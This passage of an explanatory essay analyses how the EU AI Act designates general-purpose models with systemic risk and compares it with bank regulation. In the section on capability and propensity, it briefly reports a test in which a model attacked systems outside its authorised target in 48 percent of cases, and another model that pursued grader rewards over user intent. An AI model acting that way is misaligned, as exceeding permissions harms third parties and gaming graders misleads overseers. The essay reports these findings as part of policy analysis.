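Scores on other benchmarks differed less. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is about 7 points, compared with 55 on ARC-AGI-3. Someone could reasonably put both models in the leading group based on OSWorld alone, but not based on ARC-AGI-3 alone. This is a good reason to use several benchmarks, although a regulator would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

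### Does a former leader keep its status?

Take a model that led the field in March 2026 and has not changed since. Does it still have high-impact capabilities in December?

The ordinary meaning of "most advanced" suggests that a model no longer has high-impact capabilities once newer models are far ahead of it. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since the Commission rejects any fixed level of capability and expects the level to change as capabilities increase. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that when the cut-off rises, some models may no longer have high-impact capabilities. A practical argument for this reading is that a small supervisory team can protect more people by examining the newest models than by checking paperwork for old ones.

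On the other hand, the March model can still do everything it could do then. If it could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, it probably still can, unless the hospital has improved its defences. It may also have many more users now. If its developer released it for anyone to download, nobody can take back the copies.

The model should not still count as having high-impact capabilities just because it matched the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models when it was new. A lawyer might argue that it should, since that record cannot change. But GPT-3 was among the most advanced language models in 2020, so by that argument every model that writes as well as GPT-3 would have high-impact capabilities forever, and "most advanced" would no longer distinguish anything.

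Article 3(64) is best read to mean that a model can lose high-impact capabilities simply because other models overtake it. It is less certain whether the model then loses its legal status. Under the guidelines, the Commission judges a provider's objection by the state of the field at notification. Providers of models that the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months, but the guidelines describe no similar request for a model that entered the category by exceeding the compute threshold. The provider of the March model could therefore keep its duties in practice after the model has stopped meeting the definition.

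It may also be hard to tell whether a model has been overtaken or updated. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore legally be an update to GPT-6 Astra if both came from the same run, but a separate model that had overtaken it if it came from a new one.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A model's *capability* is what it can do, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do. In the earlier example of the login pages, building whole applications is a capability, while deriving secret codes from the time of day is a propensity. The risk depends on both, and on circumstances outside the model, such as how many products contain the flaw and whether attackers know about it.

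A more capable model can be less likely to exceed its permissions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would do so when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, attacked or entered something outside the authorised target in 48 percent of cases. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, never did. But the improvement may not carry over to other behaviour or later versions. Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but "pretty misaligned", and reported that it often pursued what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted.

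Article 3(64) covers only capability, so a provider can't avoid classification by showing that its model behaves well, at least if the good behaviour comes from safety measures. The guidelines explicitly reject that argument because the measures reduce a risk that the provider must still assess. This is sensible, since someone who obtains a copy of the model may be able to remove its safety training without removing the underlying capability.

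*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, argues that a model can be less capable overall than the leading models and still be dangerous, for instance because it readily helps with cyberattacks. The study proposes adding *safety benchmarks*, which test for particular harms, to the tests of general capability. A model could then receive the systemic-risk label based on both its capabilities and its harmful tendencies.

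Vanschoren would divide the testing into two tiers:

- **Tier 1** would apply to every general-purpose model. It would combine inexpensive capability tests with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below the minimum and raised no warning signs would normally need no further testing.
- **Tier 2** would apply to models above the minimum, and to models meant for high-risk areas such as medical diagnosis, whatever their score. It would test for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons.

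Safety tests would catch some models that a general score misses, but they are not yet good enough for the law to rely on them heavily. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and warns that many cover only narrow aspects of safety, while some use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Fixed tests can also miss dangers nobody has foreseen, so Vanschoren wants human experts to try to provoke harmful behaviour as well.

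Some of the proposed safety benchmarks measure capability rather than propensity. For loss of control, Vanschoren's example is the length of tasks an AI agent can complete on its own with 50 percent reliability. A model could finish a week's work alone without ever resisting a human instruction, and a much weaker model that resisted constantly might be easy to stop.

The proposal also fits the Act less well than the study suggests. Vanschoren's summary of Article 3(65) omits the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the full definition, a weak model's tendency to cause harm is not enough to make it a systemic risk. The Commission could still designate such a model if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models, but a bad result on a safety benchmark would not prove either.

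## How a model is classified as posing systemic risk

A general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions in Article 51(1). Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities. Under point (b), the Commission decides, using criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

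The first route depends on providers, who must report their own models. The second lets the Commission classify a model that its provider never reported, or one whose training compute is too low to raise a presumption.

### The compute threshold

Because capabilities are hard to compare, Article 51(2) sets a threshold based on training compute. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, describes training compute as a useful proxy for capabilities because it correlates with benchmark results.

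A model below the threshold can still meet point (a). For example, a provider must report a model that used only 5 × 10²⁴ operations if benchmarks place it among the most advanced.

The usual estimate for a language model is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve that prediction.

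| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The second model learned from more text but is only about a third of the size.

A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Suppose a model has 700 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁴. Counting all 700 billion parameters would give 6.3 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

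*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the outside studies for the Joint Research Centre, also describes a method based on hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but averages 40 percent of that speed. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A company can make this calculation when it books the chips.

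#### What reinforcement learning adds

Training usually continues after a model has learned from its initial text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Recital 111 counts all computation intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data.

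Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model attempts 5 million tasks 100 times each and generates 15,000 tokens per attempt, or 7.5 trillion tokens in total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains the model on every attempt, this stage adds 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

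If the developer left out the compute used to generate the attempts, the total would be about 9.5 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply. Recital 111 supports including that compute, since the model learns from those attempts.

After release, a developer can make a model more useful by letting it work longer on each question, without adding to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute rules and finds that none imposes duties based on the computation a model uses to answer questions. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to reach leading capabilities while staying below a compute threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models. Hacker and colleagues note that reinforcement learning and more efficient training also weaken a test based on compute.

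### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy that includes the 2026 amendments, sets out the procedure. When a model meets point (a), or it becomes known that it will, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet that point.

The second of these deadlines can arrive long before training ends. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act explains that large training runs require providers to allocate compute in advance, so they can know early that a model will exceed the threshold. If the company with 10,000 chips settles its training plan on 1 March, it should therefore notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training doesn't start until summer. Erben and colleagues propose triggering notification when a developer commits resources to the initial training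 run. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be that a model will exceed the threshold.

Early notice matters most for models that a company plans to release openly, because the Act's duties may be harder to meet after release.

With its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it has to prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model keeps its classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

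If a provider doesn't report a model that poses systemic risk, the Commission can still designate it as such once it learns of the model.

### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

On one reading of Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk, because the model need only meet "any of the following conditions" and point (a) mentions nothing else. Recital 111 supports this reading, since it treats a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach.

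Hacker and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model must also pose a risk that meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), including having a significant impact and being able to spread across the value chain. Otherwise, they say, the law would classify every leading model as posing systemic risk, even one that posed none because it had "near-perfect guardrails".

The rebuttal procedure is a better argument than the guardrails for the view that high-impact capabilities do not always settle whether a model poses systemic risk. Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue that its model presents no systemic risk even though it has high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a). If those capabilities always settled the matter, no such argument could succeed, and Article 52(2) would have no purpose.

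But Article 52(2) also limits that conclusion. The exception is meant to be rare, and the provider must prove that its model qualifies, so the Commission doesn't have to establish every element of Article 3(65) before the duties apply. The two provisions are most consistent if high-impact capabilities classify a model by default and Article 3(65) gives its provider a possible defence.

A model might be able to explain how to make a dangerous virus but have safeguards that block practically every request for such help. If capabilities alone are enough to classify the model as posing systemic risk, its provider owes all the duties in Article 55. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, the provider might avoid those duties by proving that the safeguards work. It would then have no duty under Article 55 to keep testing the model or to protect it from theft, even though a thief might be able to remove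 the safeguards.

The Commission's guidelines prevent this outcome by limiting the provider to arguments about the model's capabilities. A court could accept Hacker and colleagues' reading and still rule against the provider of the guarded model if it assessed the risk before safeguards. A provider whose model led the field in mathematics and translation but gave attackers little help would have a better chance of winning.

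### Designation under Annex XIII

For the second route, the Commission must take seven criteria into account. In Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the legal text, the list begins with the size of the model:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by other variables such as estimated cost, training time or energy use;
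- (d) the model's types of input and output, such as text or images, the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type, and specific inputs and outputs such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including the number of tasks it can do without additional training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
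- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the internal market;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

For criterion (f), the EU AI Act presumes a high impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The users only have to be registered, so the presumption could apply even if half of them never use the model. The presumption covers only this criterion, so the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model as posing systemic risk.

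Annex XIII does not weight its criteria. According to Recital 111, the European Commission should make an overall assessment of them. The Commission explains in its FAQ on AI agents that a single criterion, such as a model's autonomy or use of tools, can still be decisive.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation no sooner than six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A fall from 12,000 business users to 2,000 might be one. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it does and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

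#### A biology model outside the rules

Designation seems the obvious way to cover a specialised model that is dangerous despite modest training compute. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based this judgement on plausibility rather than an experiment, and they cite other researchers who think such tools add little to the real danger.

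The Commission can designate only a *general-purpose* model as posing systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10²³ FLOP plus the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins instead. It seems to fit Annex XIII well, because it is one of the leading models for protein design and criterion (d) mentions biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, although the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment.

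Their compute figure for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, needs correcting. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 771 billion training tokens, but the usual formula yields only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model of that size trained on that many tokens. The published figure is much closer to what the 98-billion-parameter version would need. The small version, which anyone can download, therefore probably fails the compute part of the guidelines' test as well as the language part, which strengthens the conclusion that the Act does not cover it.

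### Measuring reach

Annex XIII names reach as a criterion but gives no numbers apart from the threshold of 10,000 business users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure it. The paper defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, for example by typing questions into a chatbot. People who only read an article that the model wrote don't count, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

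Companies that make a model available would report how many people in the EU used it each month. A person would count as a user after sending more than a set number of requests, which the study does not specify. Where a service requires no registration, the company would count internet addresses instead. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. If three companies host the same open model and have 600,000, 700,000 and 900,000 users, the model's reach is 2.2 million, although no single company has a million. Someone who uses two of the services counts twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect such errors to be negligible overall.

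Röttger and colleagues suggest that the level relevant to systemic-risk status is "likely millions of users". Small hosts would not have to report, and CADE's summary of the study, *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, describes these as providers with only a few thousand users. They rejected downloads and search traffic as substitutes because neither shows how many people use a model. Surveys would not work well either, since people often know that they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it.

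The proposal would miss some of the exposure that makes a model dangerous. In the earlier example of the faulty login pages, the model's code was in 5,000 products. If each product came from a different firm, the model would have 5,000 business users, half the number needed for the presumption in Annex XIII. The patients and shoppers whose accounts are at risk wouldn't count, because they never interact with the model.

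The proposal would add a different kind of risk. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias, meaning a model's tendency to present information selectively. A chatbot might, for example, argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it. The effect on one person may be tiny, but across millions of conversations it could shift public opinion, even if the model isn't among the most advanced and nobody misuses it. Röttger and colleagues think a model's reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but harms of this kind are almost certainly already happening.

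It is doubtful whether the Act's definition covers such harms. On the level reading of Article 3(65), a bias that is equally strong in older and newer models is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission might therefore designate a popular older model for its reach, but on that reading the provider would not have to assess the bias, because it is not a "systemic risk". Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand the monthly reports, which would have to come from hosting companies as well as developers.

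### The position in December 2026

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it can't confidently rule out. The true number must be higher, because the list stops in mid-2025 and omits the leading models of 2026. The list also doesn't show how many models carry legal duties, because it includes models regardless of their status on the EU market and one that was still in training.

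Many developers don't publish their training compute. When they don't, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores, and in its tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One model in Meta's Llama 3 family used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the smaller model in the table above. Its benchmark scores gave an estimate of 2.0 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, although the actual figure is below it. The regulator therefore needs the provider's own records as well as public test results.

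The number of models above the threshold will probably keep rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that there will be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This list should provide an official count, but the Commission does not appear to have published it yet. There is also no public sign that the Commission has designated a model or accepted a rebuttal. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, but did not mention any designation or accepted rebuttal. The Commission could have accepted a rebuttal without the public knowing, because Article 52 doesn't require it to publish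 its reasons.

Much of the process takes place in private. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission question-and-answer page, describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's first choice for checking compliance. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to develop its own ways to verify what providers declare, including their compute use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also identifies reliance on self-reported figures as a weakness of compute rules.

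The threshold is still 10²⁵. *Beyond Training* listed it as in force in September 2026, and no delegated act changing it has become public since. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no formula or timetable. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

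That change would have removed the presumption for 23 of the 25 models in Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate. Only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 exceed 10²⁶. The Commission could still have classified the other 23 by other means. Even if the Commission adopted such an amendment in December 2026, the Parliament and the Council would normally have until March 2027 to object before it could take effect.

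## Systemic risk in financial regulation

Bank supervisors imposed extra duties on a few firms long before the AI Act did so for a few models. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, published its first list of globally important banks in 2011. It updates the list every November with new data, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). Banks on the list must hold extra capital because their failure could damage the financial system worldwide.

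### What could break

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the chance that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one or a few of its parts. The evidence for it is correlation, meaning that most or all of the parts get into trouble together. Forty banks failing in the same month is probably evidence of systemic risk, unlike the failure of a single bank that lent badly.

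The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls this probably the best definition to date, but objects that "breakdown" is vague. For example, it is hard to say whether the 2007 run on Northern Rock, a single British bank, created any risk of the financial system breaking down.

Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, is more specific about the outcome. In his working definition, an economic shock sets off a chain of failures among markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and as a result capital becomes more expensive or harder to obtain. He separates this from *systematic* risk, the ordinary market swings that affect nearly all investors and that nobody can avoid by spreading investments. A fall in share prices that leaves companies able to borrow as before would be systematic but not systemic. (Hacker and colleagues credit Schwarcz with another well-known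 definition, about successive losses along a chain of institutions, but he was quoting Kaufman.)

EU law has had its own definition of systemic risk since 2010, in Article 2(c) of *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created the European Systemic Risk Board. It defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for both the real economy and the functioning of the internal market. Legislators reworded the definition in 2019, so that serious harm to the economy of a single member state is now enough to meet the real-economy condition. Articles on the AI Act often still quote the old version. The same regulation defines the financial system as all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures, so a regulator knows which system the disruption has to affect.

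### How banks fail together

*Contagion* is the spread of failure through the links between banks. Suppose Bank A can't repay the 8 million euros it owes Bank B. If that loss is larger than B's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, B becomes insolvent and may be unable to repay the 6 million it owes Bank C.

| Bank | Capital before the loss | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 8, owed by A | Insolvent, short by 3 |
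| C | 4 | 6, owed by B | Insolvent, short by 2 |

C had no dealings with A and may never have known about its problems. If B had started with 9 in capital, it would have survived with 1 left and C would have lost nothing. Kaufman and Scott point out that, in general, a chain continues only while the loss exceeds the capital of each bank it reaches.

The example also assumes that C gets none of its 6 million back. B's debts exceed its remaining assets by only 3 million, so C would lose at most 3 million in an orderly sale of those assets and would survive. C fails only if it loses more than 4 million, which could happen if a rushed sale of B's assets raises far less than they were worth.

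This may help explain why Kaufman and Scott found so little evidence of contagion bringing down healthy banks. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The US government protected them all, but congressional staff calculated that without this protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents of every dollar. None would have if creditors had lost 10 cents, which was still more than twice the actual loss. A later simulation of overnight lending between US banks gave similar results.

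Before he looked at these figures with Scott, Kaufman had dismissed "systemic risk" in *The Myth of Systemic Risk* (1999) as a "scare term" that regulators use to justify their own actions. Schwarcz cites an estimate that contagion and related cash shortages caused between a third and a half of US bank failures in the early 1930s, but he also cites researchers who blame the banks' own weaknesses.

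*Common exposure* can make banks fail together even if they have no links to each other. Suppose Banks D, E and F have capital of 5, 4 and 6, and each holds 50 worth of the same mortgage bonds. If the bonds lose 14 percent of their value, each bank loses 7, and all three fail at once. A limit on lending between banks could have saved Bank C in the earlier example, but it would not help D, E or F.

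A smaller shock can combine the two mechanisms. If the bonds fall by 9 percent, each bank loses 4.5, and only E fails. But if E then has to sell its bonds, and the sale pushes the price to 13 percent below where it started, D and F will each have lost 6.5 in total and will fail too. E's failure has then spread to D and F through the price of the bonds, even though none of the three owed the others money.

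In 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default after Russia stopped paying its debts. According to Schwarcz, US officials feared that the fund's trading partners would all rush to close their positions, which would drive prices down and cause further losses. The Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of the fund's debts before that could happen.

Kaufman and Scott conclude that common exposures cause trouble more often than chains of defaults, at least in the short term. In the United States, problems at one bank spread almost exclusively to banks with similar investments. The financial crisis of 2007–2009, which came after they wrote, also involved a shared weakness. Keller, Martins Pereira and Pires (2024), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, point out that international capital rules relied heavily on credit rating agencies,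 whose models misjudged the risks.

They also describe a *build-up over time*, which makes the whole system more fragile before anything goes wrong. In a boom, banks lend too freely because recent losses have been low. Suppose a bank lends 80 percent of the price of any house. It lends €160,000 on a house that costs €200,000. After prices rise by half, it lends €240,000 on the same house and still considers the loan safe. If the price then returns to €200,000, the loan exceeds the value of the house by €40,000. If every bank has lent this way, the build-up has also created a common exposure to falling house prices.

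### Turning the concept into a score

Taylor argues in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* that a clear definition and measure are essential for limiting government bailouts, because a firm whose failure did not meet the definition would have no claim to a bailout. The closest thing to such a measure is the scoring method of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. The method estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, rather than how likely the bank is to fail.

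It has five categories, covering 13 indicators in total:

- **Size**
- **Interconnectedness**, meaning the bank's dealings with other financial institutions
- **Substitutability**, or how hard it would be for others to take over services such as processing payments
- **Complexity**, for example large holdings of derivatives
- **Cross-border activity**

A bank's score in each category reflects its share of the total for a sample of large banks. Scores are in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a bank with 2 percent of the total gets 200 points. The final score is the average of the five category scores.

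The Basel Committee averages a bank's scores in five categories, but it caps the substitutability score at 500 points because it found in 2013 that this category had a larger effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets. A bank that scores 150 for size, 150 for interconnectedness, 700 for substitutability, 100 for complexity and 200 for cross-border activity would average 260 without the cap and 220 with it.

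Under the Basel Committee's thresholds, a bank needs a score of at least 130 points to count as globally systemically important. Its score determines its "bucket", which sets how much extra capital it must hold as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report by 第一财经, covers the latest list of these banks.

| Score | Bucket | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
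|---|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 2 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 3 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 4 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 5 | 3.5% | 0 |

The cap therefore moves the bank in the example from bucket 2 to bucket 1, which lowers its capital requirement by half a percentage point. The top bucket is left empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further.

Supervisors can use their judgement to put a bank in a bucket that doesn't match its score, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2025). They also have to watch for manipulation. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that banks made sizeable changes to their positions around the end of the year, when the data for the score are collected. An amended version of the scoring rules takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to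 the Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023).

### A designation fails in court

The United States tried a less mechanical approach for financial companies other than banks. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act let a panel of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), designate a company if its "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2016) lists four designated companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. Only MetLife, a life insurer, challenged its designation in court.

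In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) overturned the council's designation of MetLife as systemically important. The judge found that the council had set aside two definitions in its own published guidance, one concerning financial distress and the other concerning what counts as a threat to financial stability. Under the guidance, the council was supposed to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it considered only what would happen if MetLife got into trouble. The judge also faulted the council for ignoring what the designation would cost MetLife.

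The ruling did not reject the idea of designating insurers. The court considered MetLife eligible, according to *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher. The government appealed but settled in January 2018, according to the encyclopedia article *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, so no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

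A provider that the Commission designates under Annex XIII of the AI Act could try a similar argument. Article 3(2) defines risk by both probability and severity, but none of the seven criteria in Annex XIII measures how likely harm is. The Commission could answer that Article 51(1)(b) requires only that a model's capabilities or impact be equivalent to those of the leading models, so it doesn't have to prove how likely harm is. Its case would be weaker if it ignored its own guidelines, because EU courts generally expect it to follow them or justify departing from them.

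Providers of models above the compute threshold have less room for such a challenge, because the presumption in Article 51(2) means the Commission does not have to make a case against each model.

### What the AI Act shares with bank regulation

The AI Act and banking regulation both give special duties to a few actors and use indicators to choose them. Both also combine a numerical test with official judgement. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, just as supervisors can override a bank's score.

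The regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models both rest on Article 114 of the EU treaty, and both definitions of systemic risk mention the market. The financial definition refers to the functioning of the internal market alongside the real economy, which gives some support to an economic reading of "Union market" in the AI Act. But the AI Act's definition also lists fundamental rights and society as a whole, which the financial definition does not mention.

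| | Globally important banks | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| System at risk | The financial system | None named |
| Links between actors | A fifth of the score | No criterion |
| Difficulty of replacement | A fifth of the score, up to a cap | No criterion |
| Levels of duty | Five buckets | One category |
| Main extra duty | Hold more capital | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model |

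The most important difference is that the AI Act doesn't name a system whose breakdown it is meant to prevent. Article 3(65) mentions the Union market, but requires only a significant impact on it. In the earlier example of the faulty login pages, attackers could cause a significant impact by emptying thousands of accounts while the market as a whole kept working. That loss would not be systemic under Kaufman and Scott's definition.

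The Act also has no measure of the links between a model and its users, or among the users themselves. Suppose two models each have 12,000 registered business users in the EU. Hairdressers use the first to write advertisements. Hospitals, payment companies and power suppliers that depend on each other use the second to run their operations. Annex XIII presumes that both models have a high impact on the market. None of its criteria covers how much the users depend on the model, how much they depend on each other or how quickly they could switch to another model. Bank supervisors would consider at least some of these questions essential.

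The numerical tests also respond differently to industry-wide growth. A Basel score is a share of a total, so no score changes if every bank in the sample doubles in size. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative, but its compute threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ operations with no automatic adjustment, so more models exceed it if every developer doubles its training compute. US regulators have had a similar problem with fixed numbers in their formula for extra bank capital, and in March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed adjusting that formula every year for economic growth and inflation.

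### Does the risk come from inside the system?

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the AI Act has changed the concept of systemic risk. In finance, the risk arises inside the system, because banks and markets depend on each other and one failure can set off others. General-purpose models can also cause failures of this kind, but many of their risks arise from their interaction with society. Carey's examples include weaker democratic processes and deeper inequality. These risks are also more speculative and diffuse than those in finance, which are well documented from past crises.

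The contrast with finance is slightly overstated. Financial crises often begin with an event outside the banking system, such as Russia's default in 1998, and grow into a wider collapse through a mechanism inside it, such as loans between banks or investments they have in common. The better test for AI is therefore whether a similar mechanism exists, wherever the harm starts.

The financial concept of systemic risk does fit some AI risks. A model used in thousands of products is a common exposure, much like the mortgage bonds that Banks D, E and F all held. If the model writes the same flaw into 5,000 login pages, all of them are vulnerable at once, even if the firms that sell them have no dealings with each other. Kaufman and Scott's evidence strengthens this reply to Carey, because common exposures caused trouble among banks more often than chains of failures did. The absence of such a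 chain is therefore not a good reason to deny that a risk is systemic.

The reply doesn't work for every risk the Act is meant to cover. If a model helps one person make a weapon, the harm could be enormous, but it wouldn't come from a fault shared by many products. The same is true if one campaign uses a model to mislead voters. In both cases the harm comes from a deliberate act rather than from a failure that spreads, as in a bank run, so Carey is right that they stretch the concept beyond its financial meaning.

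Even where the comparison with common exposure works, the Act applies only part of it. Hacker and colleagues warn that several models trained on similar data can fail in the same way at the same time, but Article 55 gives each provider duties for its own models. A bank supervisor who examined D, E and F separately might likewise judge each bank's bonds to be a reasonable investment and miss the danger of all three failing together.

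### AI inside the financial system

AI can also cause systemic risk in the original, financial sense. Keller and her co-authors studied whether the AI Act would address this risk, based on the proposal as it stood in February 2023, which predated the final rules on general-purpose models.

AI could make a financial crisis more likely or more severe in several ways. Many banks rely on the same few technology companies, so an outage at one supplier could disrupt them all. Banks that use similar models trained on similar data may also buy and sell the same assets at the same time. A model trained on past events may fail to detect a new kind of danger, which would allow risks to build up unnoticed. These arguments describe how such failures could happen and do not include measurements of how often they occur.

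The proposal covered almost none of this. Its "high risk" category depended on possible harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In finance, it covered AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, mainly because such systems might discriminate. A bank would therefore have had to check whether its lending model treated applicants unfairly, but not whether many banks using similar models would all stop lending at once. The proposal did let the Commission consider whether a system could harm many people, but Keller and colleagues argue that harm to many people is different from losses that spread from one firm to another.

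They considered two possible justifications for the gap. The EU might have left the problem to existing financial law, but they found that this law covered only parts of it, such as algorithmic trading. Or the EU might have prioritised more serious risks, which they thought was hard to defend after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. They also suggested that the Act could increase the danger, because common requirements might lead firms to build similar AI systems that fail in similar ways.

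The final Act closes only part of this gap. A leading general-purpose model that could disrupt banks across Europe may now fall under Article 3(65), and its provider would have to assess that risk. Specialised trading or lending models are not covered, however many banks use them, because they are not general-purpose models. Financial law has also changed since Keller and colleagues wrote. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that are critical to the sector, judged partly by how easily banks could replace them. This brings shared suppliers under supervision, but it does not stop banks from using different suppliers' models that all make the same mistake.

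## Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

The EU extended the term "systemic risk" beyond finance in 2022, when it adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms. The DSA doesn't define the term. Article 34 requires the largest services to assess "any systemic risks" they create in the EU, and lists four groups of risk that every assessment must include. The list is only a minimum, so a provider needs a definition to decide whether any other risk counts.

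### Which services must assess which risks

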